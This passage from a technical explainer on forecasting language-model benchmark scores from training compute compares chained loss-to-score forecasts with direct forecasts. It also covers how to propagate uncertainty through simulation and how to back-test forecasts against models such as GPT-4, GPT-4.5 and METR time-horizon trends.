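| ARC-Challenge | 5.7 | 4.7 | Same | 10.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.2 | 3.8 | Same | 8.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.2 | 4.0 | Same | 5.2 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 0.9 | Same | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.8 | 0.7 | Opposite | 3.1 |
| Social IQa | 4.0 | 2.8 | Opposite | 1.2 |
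| PIQA | 1.1 | 1.9 | Opposite | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 0.2 | Opposite | 0.6 |

Measured in points, the two steps' errors add when they go in the same direction and subtract when they go in opposite directions. ARC-Challenge has the largest error because both steps made the forecast too low, each by about 5 points. The two steps contribute about equally, averaging 2.6 and 2.4 points. Their errors go in the same direction on four tests and in opposite directions on the other four, much as independent errors would. Eight tests on one model can't establish independence, though, and the two ARC tests contain similar questions, so they hardly count as separate cases.

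A steep score map does amplify errors. Bhagia and colleagues also tried an intermediate loss that accounts for the wrong answers. Given the measured value of this loss, the map predicted scores with an average error of 2.75% instead of 3.6%. But the loss values fall in a very narrow range. On PIQA, where each question has two choices, a loss of 0.69 nats corresponds to guessing and 0.65 nats to a score of 83%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, errors of 0.6% in this loss and 0.9% in the map became an error of 2.9% in the final score. Over the eight tests, the chain's average error rose to about 5 points for both models, even though the second step had become more accurate.

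Loss on general web text gave average errors of 2.0 and 3.5 points, lower than those from the loss on correct answers. The improvement came mainly from the two ARC tests, while the forecasts for MMLU, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa got worse. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the choice of intermediate loss changed the average error by about 3 points, as much as the choice between chained and direct methods did in Krajewski and colleagues' comparison.

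Bhagia and colleagues suggest that a forecaster can spot unreliable tests in advance by measuring how much a small model's results fluctuate near the end of training. For the 7-billion-parameter target, the correlation between fluctuations in the loss and the score map's error was 0.82 across the ten tests. The correlation falls to about 0.33 without Winogrande, which has both the largest fluctuations and the largest error.

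### Why the studies disagree

The choice of direct formula explains most of the disagreement. Krajewski and colleagues' curve has two constants and is extrapolated only modestly, while the merged formula has seven constants and was fitted to very little data. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a direct curve that takes parameters and tokens separately, with only four constants. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included all those with 160 tokens per parameter. Fitting that curve to the OLMo ladder would be a much fairer test of direct forecasting than the merged formula was.

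The ratio of tokens to parameters also differs. Krajewski and colleagues compared the methods at a fixed ratio of 20, so compute alone determines model size and the amount of training text. The OLMo ladder covers ratios from 20 to 200, and the two large models have ratios of about 570 and 380, so the forecast had to extrapolate in ratio as well as in compute. A curve based only on compute ignores this ratio, whether it predicts scores or loss. When Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss law based only on compute, the error in the predicted MMLU loss for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.3% to 4.3%, although on ARC-Challenge it fell from 7.0% to 2.4%.

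The effect of extrapolation distance is harder to judge. The OLMo targets used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model, compared with less than 7 times in the Apple study. On the four tests the studies shared, the OLMo chain's average errors were 7.2% and 8.1%, only slightly above the Apple chains' 6.4% and 6.7%. The Apple chains' errors were therefore large for such a short extrapolation, perhaps because the chains were fitted to less data or because their curves didn't suit the data. The models and test formats differ too much between the studies to tell which.

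Within one ladder, forecast error grows with the distance extrapolated. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's to 0.1%, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. They also used the full ladder to forecast a 32-billion-parameter model with nearly 600 times the compute of the largest ladder model. The errors were generally larger, but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Llama 3's ARC-Challenge forecast extrapolated much further still, helped by the stronger models included in its score map.

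A direct forecast can fail even over a short extrapolation if the fitted models barely score above zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a direct curve to Delphi models trained with up to 10²² FLOP and used it to predict the GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP model. The forecast was 12 points below the actual score of 25.9%. Krajewski and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Like Bhagia and colleagues, they mostly used tests on which small models already make progress, so neither study provides much evidence about tasks that don't improve smoothly, which were the majority in Lourie, Hu and Cho's sample.

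Van Adrichem and colleagues get more data for direct forecasts by making problems easier. They control how much help the model gets, for example by showing it part of a worked solution, so that even weak models get some answers right. They then fit one curve for score against both compute and the amount of help, and use it to predict the score without help. In their best version for Delphi, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each word the weaker model writes. This version, fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points, although that model used a thousand times more compute. The method needs reference solutions, and this version also needs a suitable stronger model. But it shows that a forecaster can use models too weak to solve the problems unaided without first predicting loss.

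### Replacing the loss

A different measure might link compute to scores better than loss on general text does. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use measures taken as a model reads an expert's solution, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens and, for each test, choose whichever of the 80 combinations extrapolates best within the early part of training.

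They tried this on a single training run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted what the model would score on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps, after about 18 times as much compute. The average error was 2.4 points with the new measures, 5.9 with loss on web text and 5.5 with compute.

Forecasts from loss and from compute were about equally accurate. Loss gave the smaller error on six of the ten tests, but large misses on ARC-Challenge and BoolQ raised its average error. The new measures were best on five tests, including HellaSwag, where their error was 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for loss. But they missed by 6.9 points on OpenBookQA, where the compute curve was almost exactly right.

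This isn't quite a test of chained forecasts, because Patel and colleagues appear to have used the final loss and the final value of the new measure as measured at the end of the run. They describe no forecast of either for these ten tests. If so, the 5.9 and 2.4 points are errors of the score map alone, and forecasting its input would usually add some error. The direct curve needs only the planned number of steps, so its 5.5 points are already the error of a complete forecast. In a separate experiment on harder reasoning tests, extrapolating the new measures over about four times the compute gave an average error of 3% of their range, so the added error might be modest. These results all concern how one run continues and may not apply to a larger model.

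*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a neural network that learns the relation from earlier models instead of assuming a curve. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval without predicting its loss first. The forecast replaced the score with a smoother measure, the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. The logarithm increases by the same amount when the pass rate rises from 1% to 2% as when it rises from 40% to 80%, so weak models provide a usable trend, as they do for loss. The method still needs problems that the small models sometimes solve, because zero has no logarithm.

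An accurate forecast of this average logarithm doesn't determine the headline score, because models with different scores can have the same average logarithm. A model that passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time scores 50%. Its average logarithm is the same as that of a model that passes both 30% of the time, which scores 30%. Krajewski and colleagues avoid having to convert the average logarithm into a score by taking the logarithm of the average score instead. Their direct forecast for HumanEval missed by 1.7 points, but it extrapolated over a much shorter distance than OpenAI's.

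### Forecasts with known compute

In all of these tests, the researchers knew the exact compute of the models they were predicting, so they didn't have to guess a rival's chip count. Most of the forecasts also used models trained on the same data as the target. At the 4 points per doubling used earlier, a threefold error in compute shifts either kind of forecast by 6.3 points, about twice the gap between the chained and direct methods in the Apple study. McAleese's low estimate for GPT-4 had an effect of about that size.

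The studies also didn't compare the two methods on a mixed set of public models with guessed compute, which is the situation most outside forecasters face. An outsider might prefer the chain mainly because its score map can include open models with undisclosed compute, but general loss may be a poor guide to the abilities of such a mixed set. When Patel and colleagues compared 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks, the rank correlation between loss on web text and score averaged only 0.36. A combination of their new measures, chosen using scores on other benchmarks, reached 0.81. These models had all gone through post-training, so the low figure doesn't rule out a useful score map for base models.

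## Stating the uncertainty and checking a forecast

A chained forecast should include a prediction interval. The simplest reliable way to get one is to simulate the whole chain many times. The propagation formula gives a quick estimate, but a simulation also handles nonlinear curves and asymmetric ranges.

### Simulating the chain

Each pass runs through the chain once, with a random value for every uncertain quantity:

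1. Draw the number of chips, peak speed, utilisation, running time and share from their ranges, and multiply them to get the compute. Draw a ratio of tokens to parameters and work out N and D.
2. Draw a complete set of loss-law constants and calculate the new model's loss. If the law describes older training methods, draw an annual gain in efficiency too.
3. Draw a score map and read the score at that loss.
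4. Add a random amount of scatter for the new model, and record the score.

After 10,000 passes, the 500th lowest and 500th highest scores are the ends of a 90% interval.

The ranges in the first step need a stated probability. On a logarithmic scale, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the median. If the factor of 3.9 from the hardware estimate is a 90% range, the standard deviation is a factor of 2.3. If 3.9 is the standard deviation, the 90% range is a factor of 9.4.

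The constants in the second step come from a bootstrap, in which the forecaster resamples the training runs with replacement, refits the law, and keeps all the constants from that refit together. Besiroglu and colleagues did this 4,000 times with their 240 runs. The correlations between constants can be weak, as *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) found for the model size and data constants in 1,500 resamples. Keeping each set together works whether the correlations are strong or weak, because the forecaster never has to estimate them.

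A separate bootstrap for the score map resamples the models instead of the training runs. This bootstrap is unreliable with very few models, because a resample of five contains only 3.4 different ones on average. The prediction-interval formula used for the GPT-4 forecast is safer in that case.

People often leave out the last step, which is to add the scatter of individual models around the fitted curve. Bryant and Liu explain in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) that a bootstrap measures how uncertain the fitted curve is, but not how far a new model will fall from it. With enough data, the bootstrap interval shrinks towards zero, while real models scatter as much as before. The bootstrap also can't detect that the curve has the wrong shape. Adding the scatter to the log-odds of the score, rather than to the score itself, prevents results above 100%.

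### Draws that belong together

Drawing every input independently makes errors cancel more often than they do in reality. A shortage of chips can reduce both the share and the running time, so low values of the two should tend to occur in the same pass. Fast progress in training methods should likewise tend to occur with better post-training.

An outsider who calculates the existing models' losses from a published law must use the same constants for the new model. In each pass, the forecaster draws the constants, recalculates every loss, refits the score map, and only then predicts. The GPT-4 example shows why. These are the forecasts from McAleese's five models and the later compute estimate, with the original and refitted Chinchilla constants:

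| Constants for the five models | Constants for GPT-4 | Predicted MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 87% |
| Refitted | Refitted | 79% |
| Original | Refitted | 74% |
| Refitted | Original | 94% |

The two consistent forecasts differ by 8 points, and the two mixed ones differ by 20. A simulation that drew the constants separately for each use would include many passes like the last two rows, so its interval would be much too wide.

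### Finding the step that matters most

To find the main source of uncertainty, the forecaster repeats the simulation, holding one step at its median. For the invented four-choice test, the sigmoid gives a score of 72% at a predicted loss of 1.85 nats. The assumed standard deviations are a factor of 3 for compute, 1% for the loss law, 4 points for the constants of the score map and 6 points for scatter. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.02 nats, the 90% interval runs from about 55% to 87%.

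| Held at its median | Width of the 90% interval |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 32 points |
| Compute | 26 points |
| Loss law | 30 points |
| Constants of the score map | 29 points |
| Scatter | 25 points |

Scatter contributes most to the forecast's uncertainty, but nobody can remove it before the model exists. Better information about the hardware would help more than further work on either curve. Correlated quantities that the simulation samples jointly should be fixed together, because fixing only one gives a misleading answer.

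In the same example, a forecaster who passes only the median, 1.85 nats, to the score map as if it were certain keeps only the last two sources of uncertainty. The supposed 90% interval is 24 points wide and contains the real score only about 78% of the time. The error is worse for unlikely outcomes. The model's chance of scoring above 90% is about 3% under the full chain but about 0.5% under the median-only version, which would badly mislead anyone judging whether a model might cross a danger threshold.

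### Using past misses

All of this depends on the forecaster's guesses about the size of each error. For the loss law, Bryant and Liu instead derive the interval from the law's past prediction errors. They sort the training runs by compute, fit the law to the 40% that used the least, and predict the losses of all the others. Then they raise the cutoff by 5 percentage points, refit and predict again, repeating until the cutoff passes 85%. They record each prediction error as the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses. The interval for a new model is the range of these errors after dropping the most extreme 5% at each end.

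The same procedure would work for a score map or a whole chain, given enough models. A 90% interval of this kind needs at least 19 misses, because with fewer, the required percentile lies beyond the largest miss. Misses on overlapping sets of models provide less information than the same number of independent misses.

The method assumes that the next miss will resemble the earlier ones. This is doubtful if the target is a hundred times beyond the data and most of the recorded misses came from forecasts only two or three times beyond it. Forecasts that were all too high or all too low are another warning. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends looking for such trends before relying on a fit, since they can reveal that the slope or the floor is changing.

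A small number of back-tests can't confirm that an interval is right. If a 90% interval is correct, three or more of ten independent results will fall outside it only 7% of the time, so three misses are good reason to widen it. But the 78% interval in the example would produce three or more misses less than half the time, so ten back-tests would usually fail to expose it.

### Back-tests with real models

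David Owen's back-tests at Epoch AI are the usual reference for how well scores follow scale. Owen calculated each model's loss from its parameters and tokens, then converted it into the least compute that could have produced that loss. He fitted a sigmoid to the weaker models' scores and used it to predict the stronger models' scores. For overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, the average error was 6 points when the forecast extended to ten times the compute of the fitted models. The error grew gradually as the forecast extended further.

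Individual tasks were harder to predict, though the curves still beat a simple baseline that used each task's average score. More than half of the tasks had an error below 10%, but a few had much larger errors, especially among multiple-choice tasks. A forecaster who quotes the 6 points for a single benchmark is therefore probably too confident, unless that benchmark is a broad average like MMLU.

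Owen also estimated how much compute models would need to score 80% on BIG-Bench, which is about human level. The estimate was around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% chance of reaching that score by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year, the gap between those two figures is about 16 months.

How far ahead a fit remains useful depends on the test and the measure. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted a direct curve to the logarithm of the pass rate, using progressively smaller models to predict the same large one. On the benchmark it examined, the forecasts were useful for extrapolations of up to about a hundredfold. Beyond that, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

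Finnveden's series is closer to an outsider's situation, because it tests old curves on models from several companies. Finnveden extrapolated from GPT-3 in 2020, added Google's PaLM in 2022, and added PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in 2023. With GPT-4 placed at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its average score was right on the trend. The separate benchmarks were less tidy:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 compared with the trend |
| --- | --- |
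| ARC-Challenge | Above |
| HellaSwag | On it |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | Below |
| DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic) | Below |

OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the series, and several were close to their ceilings. Finnveden had also expected better training methods and fine-tuning to put GPT-4 above the trend, so a result on the trend may have been slightly disappointing.

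By the 2023 comparison, Finnveden had changed the curves by replacing Kaplan and colleagues' loss law with Hoffmann and colleagues', which predicted faster progress even before any new model was added. The comparison therefore tests the method more than the original numbers.

A back-test is weaker when the model's compute is uncertain, as it was for PaLM-2. Finnveden used a leak to estimate its compute at between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and PaLM-2's scores fitted the forecast about equally well at either end of that range. Because the range spans a factor of almost four, a moderate forecast error can always be attributed to the compute estimate.

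### GPT-4.5 and its compute

GPT-4.5 disappointed many users when OpenAI released it in February 2025, and some took this as a sign that larger training runs had stopped yielding worthwhile gains. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tested that idea with a forecast. It fitted benchmark scores to compute for eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within an eight-month period, so training methods had little time to improve. It extended the trend to ten times GPT-4's compute, or 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5's scores were on or above the trend.

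The forecast extrapolated to only about seven times the compute of the largest Llama model, and all of these models had been post-trained. If OpenAI's post-training was better than Meta's, GPT-4.5 could match the trend even if its extra compute had achieved less than expected.

The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) allows a second check. The scale combines many benchmarks into one number, on which the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. Within families of Llama models, capability rises by about 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so ten times the compute should add 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39. The earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 is 14 times GPT-4's compute, which gives an expected gain of 0.45. The measured gain is 0.49, from 1.60 for GPT-4 to 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

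Compute alone therefore predicts GPT-4.5 well, but adding algorithmic progress makes the forecast much worse. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods added an average of about 0.3 units a year among the best models. Including almost two years of that progress raises the forecast total gain to about 1.0, twice what GPT-4.5 achieved. Even if the average is right for the best models, it probably overstates GPT-4.5's progress because it includes reasoning models, which owe much of their progress to reinforcement learning that GPT-4.5 didn't have.

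### Starting from the release date

Outsiders often know neither a model's compute nor its loss, and many forecast from release dates instead. Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods that start from either release date or compute, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Two methods predict benchmark scores directly. The other four are chains that first predict an Elo rating or PC-1 in place of loss, then use it to predict the benchmark score. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models, an idea taken from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024).

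They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors for the best models of their time, in points, were:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (direct forecast) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
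| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Three of the four chains beat the direct forecast from the same input, the opposite of what Krajewski and colleagues found for loss. The exception was the chain from compute to Elo rating, which had by far the largest error. When Pimpale and colleagues used the actual Elo ratings, the ratings predicted scores better than compute did, so most of that chain's error seems to have come from predicting the rating. But each group contained few frontier models, and some test windows were only two months long, so the ranking of the methods is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

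The forecast for software agents used the chain from date to Elo rating to score, because nearly every frontier model has a public rating. Made in early 2025, it predicted that in January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-Bench Verified and agents with a simple setup would solve 54%. The gap is so large because the software around a model strongly affects its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple setup and 62% with the best public one.

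Their intervals for when agents would reach a given score were wide and lopsided. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Epoch AI's capability scale

The scale that Ho and colleagues built avoids a problem with single benchmarks, which go from too hard to too easy within a few years. Their model is

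score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how sharply its scores rise, and σ is the standard S-shaped function from 0 to 1. (C and D here are not compute and tokens.) They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together.

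Frontier capability has risen roughly in a straight line over time, so the trend is easy to extrapolate. To test this, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to models from before September 2024, and its forecast for the following year was slightly too low. Every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model. When they allowed the slope to change, it roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

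Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 on the regularly updated version of the scale, which uses different units. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The new score is again above the trend, this time the one for reasoning models up to Astra, but one model isn't enough to establish another acceleration. Epoch AI has also changed the method to give probabilities, such as a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which a forecaster can use directly in a simulation.

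### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

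ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the historical rate gives 7.5 hours by late November 2026, and the 2025 rate gives 23 hours. A forecast based on the historical rate would have been too low by a factor of more than three, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

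The growth rate is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through to the results. An error shared by all the tasks could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months. When METR (2026) remeasured 14 models on a revised set of tasks, most of the new horizons fell within the old intervals.

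Some doublings of the time horizon can be harder than others, even when the growth rate is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some forecasters chain the two measures by converting Epoch AI's capability score into a time horizon. In Ho and colleagues' fit, the horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is the capability score, so an error of 0.3 units in C triples the horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such conversions with OpenAI's data on its own research work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the converted horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's. This shows that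 going from a benchmark to real work adds a step whose error may be larger than all the others. It doesn't show that the conversion is wrong for METR's tasks, because real work is messier than benchmark tasks.

### What these forecasts give up

A trend over time reflects everything that has driven progress so far, including better algorithms and post-training, which a chain from compute to loss handles badly. Because the trend can't separate these causes, a date-based forecast doesn't change if chip supply slows down.

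With Ho and colleagues' estimates, a compute-based forecast can account for changes in compute growth. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it contributes 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 units of capability a year. Better methods contribute about 0.30, for a total of 0.57, close to the observed 0.55. The total drops to about 0.50 if compute growth falls to 3.3 times a year, the current rate of hardware growth, and to 0.30 if compute stops growing. These figures are rough, because the value of compute differed by more than half between Llama families, and slower hardware growth would probably also slow the search for better methods.

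Date-based trends are also vulnerable to changes in what companies work on. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The same trend may not hold for tasks without that advantage. AI itself may also now be changing the pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A chained forecast can include this speedup as a faster gain in efficiency, but its older data contain no direct evidence of how large that gain should be.

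A sensible check on a chained forecast is to extrapolate the trend over time as well. If the chain gives 60% and the trend gives 85%, the forecaster should find out which assumption causes the difference before averaging the two.

### Questions to ask of a chained forecast

- Is the compute figure for one training run, and what share of the company's chips does it assume?
- Do all the losses come from the same law, tokenizer and test text?
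- How many times more compute does the new model use than the largest model in each fit?
- Do any models in the score map already score well above chance?
- Does the interval include uncertainty about compute, both curves and the scatter of a new model?
- Which errors did the forecaster treat as independent, and could they have a common cause?
- How large were the misses in back-tests at a similar distance, and did the chain beat a direct curve?
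- Does the score refer to a base model or a released one, and with what tools, attempts and reasoning limits?
- How would the forecast change if hardware growth slowed, or if the company put its chips into post-training instead?
- What score would count against the method?
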